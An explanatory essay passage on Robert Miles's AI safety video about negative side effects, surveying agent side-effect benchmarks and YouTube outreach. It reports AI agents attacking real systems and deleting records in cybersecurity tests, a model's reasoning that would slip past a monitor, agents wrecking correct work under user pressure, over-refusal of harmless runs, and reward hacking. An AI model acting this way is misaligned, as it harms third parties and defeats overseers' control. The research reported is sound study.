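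She also named a false sense of security as the main danger of relying on the penalty. Designers might see it working and leave out other safeguards, and then the system might find a gap in the penalty. The experiments support treating the penalty as a backup. In the best SafeLife result, more than a quarter of the damage remained, even though the game's designers knew exactly which cells mattered.

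### Agents that work with language

Unlike the box-moving robot, an agent built on a language model gets its task in words and has learned from human writing that people dislike broken vases. It might therefore infer common-sense constraints that its instructions leave out.

AI agents often avoid negative side effects, but not reliably. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program checked the agent's actions against the list. In a typical failure, a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on the internal ticket. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that counted as successful.

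The second figure overstates the problem. Most of it comes from ambiguous requests, such as "forward Alice's email" when there are two. For these, the test counts any change made before a clarifying question as a violation, and there is no finished result to check. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are also no longer the newest. But the instructions told every model to ask when a request was ambiguous, and in 38.8% of the runs with ambiguous requests the agent acted without asking first.

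This benchmark lists the few things an agent *may* change, so it doesn't need an endless list of things to leave alone, such as vases. That is practical in an office system, where a task involves a handful of named records, but it would be much harder in a kitchen. The benchmark also checks whether a change was permitted, not how much harm it did, so an unnecessary comment counts as much as a leaked document.

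In a smaller study of three models, asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed by 13 to 17 percentage points. An impact penalty involves a similar trade-off between caution and usefulness. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts one of the older penalties, attainable utility preservation, to these agents by replacing the extra goals with scores from several overseers.

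Other tests found more serious damage. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud service and could not undo the deletion. Agents in the simulated offices of *ClawsBench* (2026) forwarded internal financial figures to outsiders and shared whole folders without checking what was in them. GPT-5.4 also failed in the opposite way, by refusing 39 runs after seeing a harmless warning, although the same model saw the warning and carried on when it ran with different software around it.

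Agents don't always cause side effects out of ignorance. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examined what agents do when a user wrongly claims that their work is faulty. The agents damaged correct work in up to 60% of runs, and the stronger models often did so after finding evidence that the work was right.

### Were the 2026 incidents side effects?

The hardest cases for the 2017 explanation come from cybersecurity tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems. The testers had asked each model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like the target's and deleted some of its records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that real systems then installed.

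The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 such actions. Schneier calls this "genie behavior". AISI points out that the test conditions, which can include switching off a model's safety filters, do not reflect how the public uses these models.

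There is a good case for calling these incidents side effects, because the models harmed people their task didn't mention while pursuing that task. Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the assigned exercise, and it never told them in its prompts which systems were off limits. Opus 4.7 fits the description best. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run and supplied the missing constraint, through clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

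Mythos 5's behaviour is explained less well by saying that the model was simply unaware of side effects, because it could describe the harm and still go ahead. Anthropic replayed its run with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

That alone would still fit Amodei and colleagues' argument, which requires only that the vase has no weight in the robot's objective. But Mythos 5 did eventually stop, which suggests that it gave harm some weight. Anthropic attributes the behavior to recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which the model kept interpreting the evidence in the way that let it continue. The story of the box and the vase includes no such reasoning, because the robot doesn't need to convince itself that the vase is fake before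 breaking it.

Mythos 5 also did harm by using other people's systems to complete its task, so it is closer to Miles's stop-button robot than to the robot that breaks a vase. The assigned task was itself an attack, so part of the failure was attacking the wrong target. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

"Side effect" therefore describes the outcome fairly, but in Mythos 5's case a missing term in the objective is at most part of the cause. Adding an impact penalty would not have helped if it relied on the model's own account of its surroundings and the model had concluded that nothing around it was real. Anthropic found a similar weakness in one of its monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated.

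## What part has the video played in AI safety education?

There is little evidence about the influence of "Avoiding Negative Side Effects" on its own, because people who recommend or study Miles's work nearly always refer to the series or the whole channel.

### Why Miles teaches on YouTube

On Clearer Thinking, Miles argues that videos spread more ideas than people admit. He says that people, himself included, often learn an argument from a video or a tweet but credit the book it came from, because the book sounds more impressive. He thinks this makes YouTube a neglected place to explain research, although anyone who works there has to accept some loss of status.

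Miles wants each video to be the best one on its subject, and he sees no reason to make one if he would send a curious person to somebody else's. As a result he works slowly, abandons videos halfway through and publishes irregularly, which is bad for a channel on YouTube. He can work this way because he doesn't depend on advertising. His money comes from Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly, and from a grant by the Long-Term Future Fund. He also thinks people overestimate how much they have to simplify.

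At first Miles worried that he might say something wrong and make matters worse. He went ahead because the subject is so interesting that someone else would have made the videos if he hadn't, and he hoped to be more careful than that person.

By 2021 it also bothered him that people enjoyed the videos, had something to discuss at dinner parties, and then went on with their lives. So he started a community on Discord, a chat platform, with about a hundred of his Patreon supporters. A bot called Stampy, named after his stamp collector, brought in questions from the YouTube comments. Members drafted answers, and Stampy posted those that enough members endorsed. Endorsements counted for more if they came from people whose own answers had been endorsed.

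### Who has used the videos

The clearest sign of the video in a university course comes from a Cambridge lecture on 1 March 2018. In the slides, *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Avin (2018) recommended Robert Miles's "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on YouTube to students who wanted to learn more. Avin probably meant the series, though the Computerphile interview has almost the same title.

Avin also recommended Engineering Safe AI, a weekly seminar group. Miles gave the talk at its launch, according to the University of Cambridge's *Engineering Safe AI*. The group later held a session on side effects, and the listing, *Approaches to avoiding negative side effects*, gave four research papers as reading, including the one by Amodei and colleagues. So Miles helped to bring people in, and the detailed discussion started from the papers.

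Bloggers have mostly recommended other parts of Miles's work. Johnson (2023) suggests "Intro to AI Safety, Remastered" for anyone who needs an introduction or knows someone working on AI. Invincible Ink's *Decemberween* (2021) recommends the whole channel, although its author has little patience with the field. The post calls people who worry about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a vengeful future AI, "goofballs", and warns readers to stay away if the subject upsets them. Miles's approach evidently appealed to at least one person who was put off by more dramatic treatments of the subject.

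His channel is also one of the YouTube sources in StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, a collection of more than 14,000 documents for studying the field or training language models. This is weaker evidence of outside recognition than it looks, because the volunteers who maintain the dataset, and who also run a question-and-answer site called Stampy's FAQ, share a name with the bot from Miles's Discord.

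In November 2023, Pour reported that the channel had 145,000 subscribers and that its most popular video had about 600,000 views. In 2021, Greenberg had mentioned videos with close to a million views, but he may have been including Computerphile videos.

### What is a minute of Miles worth?

In 2025 two people who help to fund AI safety projects tried to work out which YouTube channels give the best value. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, worked with Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects. The study estimates, for each channel:

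quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × *Q*a × *Q*f × *Q*m

and divides the result by what the videos cost, including the value of unpaid work. *Q*a is a weight for the audience, set at 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world and higher for people with more influence or more relevant skills. *Q*f measures how important the message is and how well the video conveys it. *Q*m runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the person doing the rating agrees with the message.

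Abramovitch assumed that viewers watch a third of each of Miles's videos, which gave 31.6 million minutes. He estimated the cost at $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million, which works out to about 32 minutes per dollar before weighting. He then gave Miles an audience weight of 12, three times the weight he gave Rational Animations, a channel that makes animated explainers.

Miles corrected the inputs in the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the version of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum. His channel's statistics showed 46.4 million minutes. He estimated another 97.3 million for his Computerphile videos about AI, which the study had left out. He also thought he had received only about $300,000 in total, though he got this figure by asking an AI research tool and had expected it to be higher. The choice of inputs makes a large difference to the minutes per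 dollar:

| Minutes counted | Cost of $1 million | Cost of $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's estimate | 32 | 105 |
| Miles's own channel | 46 | 155 |
| Channel and Computerphile | 144 | 479 |

The highest figure is an overestimate because it includes Computerphile's viewers but not its costs, and assigns no cost to Miles's unpaid time. One commenter replied that the $1 million was supposed to include income Miles had given up. Another pointed out that some of his grants paid for projects other than videos, which would make the videos cheaper.

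The audience weight is harder to defend. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they knew, and essentially all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But Abramovitch found most of these people around Mox, a venue in San Francisco, and he accepts that this biased the sample towards people already close to the field. Michaël Trazzi, whose own channel scored badly, objected that Miles comes to mind first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and shows his face. Trazzi also argued that even if well-placed people have heard of Miles, most of Miles's viewers may not be well placed. Abramovitch replied that many of those viewers come from Computerphile, whose young, technical audience is the one he wants to reach.

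Abramovitch used the average Miles video as the standard for the message weight, so Miles scores 1 by definition, and the score doesn't show whether Miles explains things well. A commenter on Manifund's page suggested using Anthropic's videos as the standard instead, since Miles is near the top of the range.

Other critics thought minutes were the wrong measure. Martin Percy, who makes interactive training videos, objected that YouTube's data can't show whether anyone understood what they watched. Lucia, another commenter, wanted the study to track whether viewers later changed their minds or took any action. Both are right, but Percy's objection is more serious for an explainer, because a viewer could watch all of "Avoiding Negative Side Effects" and still mistakenly think the solution is to tell the robot about vases.

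The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about existential risks, measures more than minutes watched. It surveys people on whether an article or video changed their minds, and reported an average lasting change of 22%. But it asks whether AI threatens human existence, and someone could move towards "yes" without understanding why.

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi proposed counting the actions that videos lead viewers to take. Siliconversations, a small channel, made a video urging people to email their political representatives, and about 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views. A Rational Animations video made with the campaign group ControlAI had 1.4 million views but, Trazzi believes, led to far fewer emails. Trazzi puts Miles in a separate category of technical explainers and thinks comparing channels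 within a category makes more sense. That seems sensible, because emails are a poor measure of a lesson on objective functions and, as Trazzi concedes, a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years.

### The household robot as a teaching example

Miles didn't invent the vase example, and Simon Fraser University's course note uses it too, so the example's popularity is weak evidence of his video's influence.

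The example works well because anyone can see for themselves why the robot knocks over the vase, without knowing any machine learning or believing that superintelligence is possible.

More realistic examples take longer to explain. Avin's slides describe a technology company that trains a system to assign computing tasks to machines and rewards it for getting high-priority tasks done quickly. The system does well in tests, but a few months after the company starts using it, it begins to run out of memory. An engineer changes how the machines share the load, which sets off a feedback loop in which the system creates more and more high-priority tasks of its own. This story is much closer to how companies use AI than a robot making tea is, but a newcomer needs to understand a good deal about data centres to see what went wrong.

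The robot example is so simple that it can also mislead people. Miles told Greenberg that any specific accident he describes is probably not what an advanced system would do. Greenberg answered that this doesn't matter, because the point is that many harmful strategies exist and nobody knows that the system won't choose one of them. His answer defends the argument better than it defends the example, because people remember the vase, and a broken vase looks like a problem that a careful engineer could easily fix. The lesson depends on the teacher fixing that problem and then showing what goes wrong next.

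Viewers also ask why a supposedly intelligent machine would misunderstand its instructions so badly. Miles answered in 2021 that the machine receives its goal as code written by a developer, not in English. Nobody knew how to write code that meant "work out what this person wants, using your common sense, and do that".

This answer is now badly dated, because agents built on language models take their tasks in English, not from a programmer's list of what matters that leaves out the vase. They don't work much like a machine maximising a hand-written formula, and a viewer who takes that picture literally may expect them to be far worse at understanding what people mean than they are.

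Miles has a partial reply, because he never thought goals had to be written by hand. In the same interview, he called writing the full objective by hand a "non-starter" and discussed learning it from examples of what people like. A system that learns its goal may still learn the wrong lesson about vases, as the panda experiment suggests. He also distinguished between understanding what people meant and acting on it.

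Some recent agents have recognised a possible harm and carried on anyway, which supports that distinction. These cases also show what the household robot example leaves out. The robot's objective function has a gap that somebody could in principle identify, whereas developers of a language model have to work out from its behaviour what training has taught it to pursue. The vase story doesn't show a beginner how they might do that.

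The tea robot example can also mislead a beginner who has seen no other into thinking that an AI system must be certain of its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, interviewed in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, treats this certainty as a feature of the "standard model" of AI, which he wants to replace with machines that are uncertain about what people prefer.

### From vases to timelines

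Miles has since covered a wider range of subjects. In early 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, he talked on Computerphile about his fear of an arms race between AI developers, according to Lethal Intelligence's *Curb your AI safety*. By 2025 he had made a career advice video, which gives viewers the next step he thought was missing in 2021.

Miles has also narrated videos for Rational Animations. One of them, on reward hacking, uses real experiments, whereas the 2017 series used an imaginary robot. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the robot flipped the red block upside down. In another, people rewarded a simulated hand for grasping a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. These cases are almost as easy to follow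 as the vase, and they really happened. The second also shows that a goal can go wrong even when people judge the results themselves instead of relying on a hand-written formula.

The most popular newer videos instead describe how AI might develop. Rational Animations' *What happens if AI just keeps getting smarter?* (2025) follows a timeline from today's chatbots to machines vastly more capable than all of humanity. A video by AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, dramatises a forecast called AI 2027 and has had 8.9 million views, roughly fifteen times as many as Miles's most popular video had in 2023. A commenter on *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context* complained that the video leaves out the important caveat that the forecast depends heavily on its authors' guesses.

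Viewers can learn from a scenario how soon something might happen and how bad it might be, which they can't learn from the vase example. But they can check the argument about the vase, whereas with a timeline they mostly have to decide whether to trust the forecasters.

*What's going on in video in AI safety these days* lists Miles among several makers of long videos, and Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* announces three months of paid, full-time work for twenty more creators. Mox justifies the expense with a figure of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar, although Abramovitch had written that his study shouldn't cause large shifts in funding.
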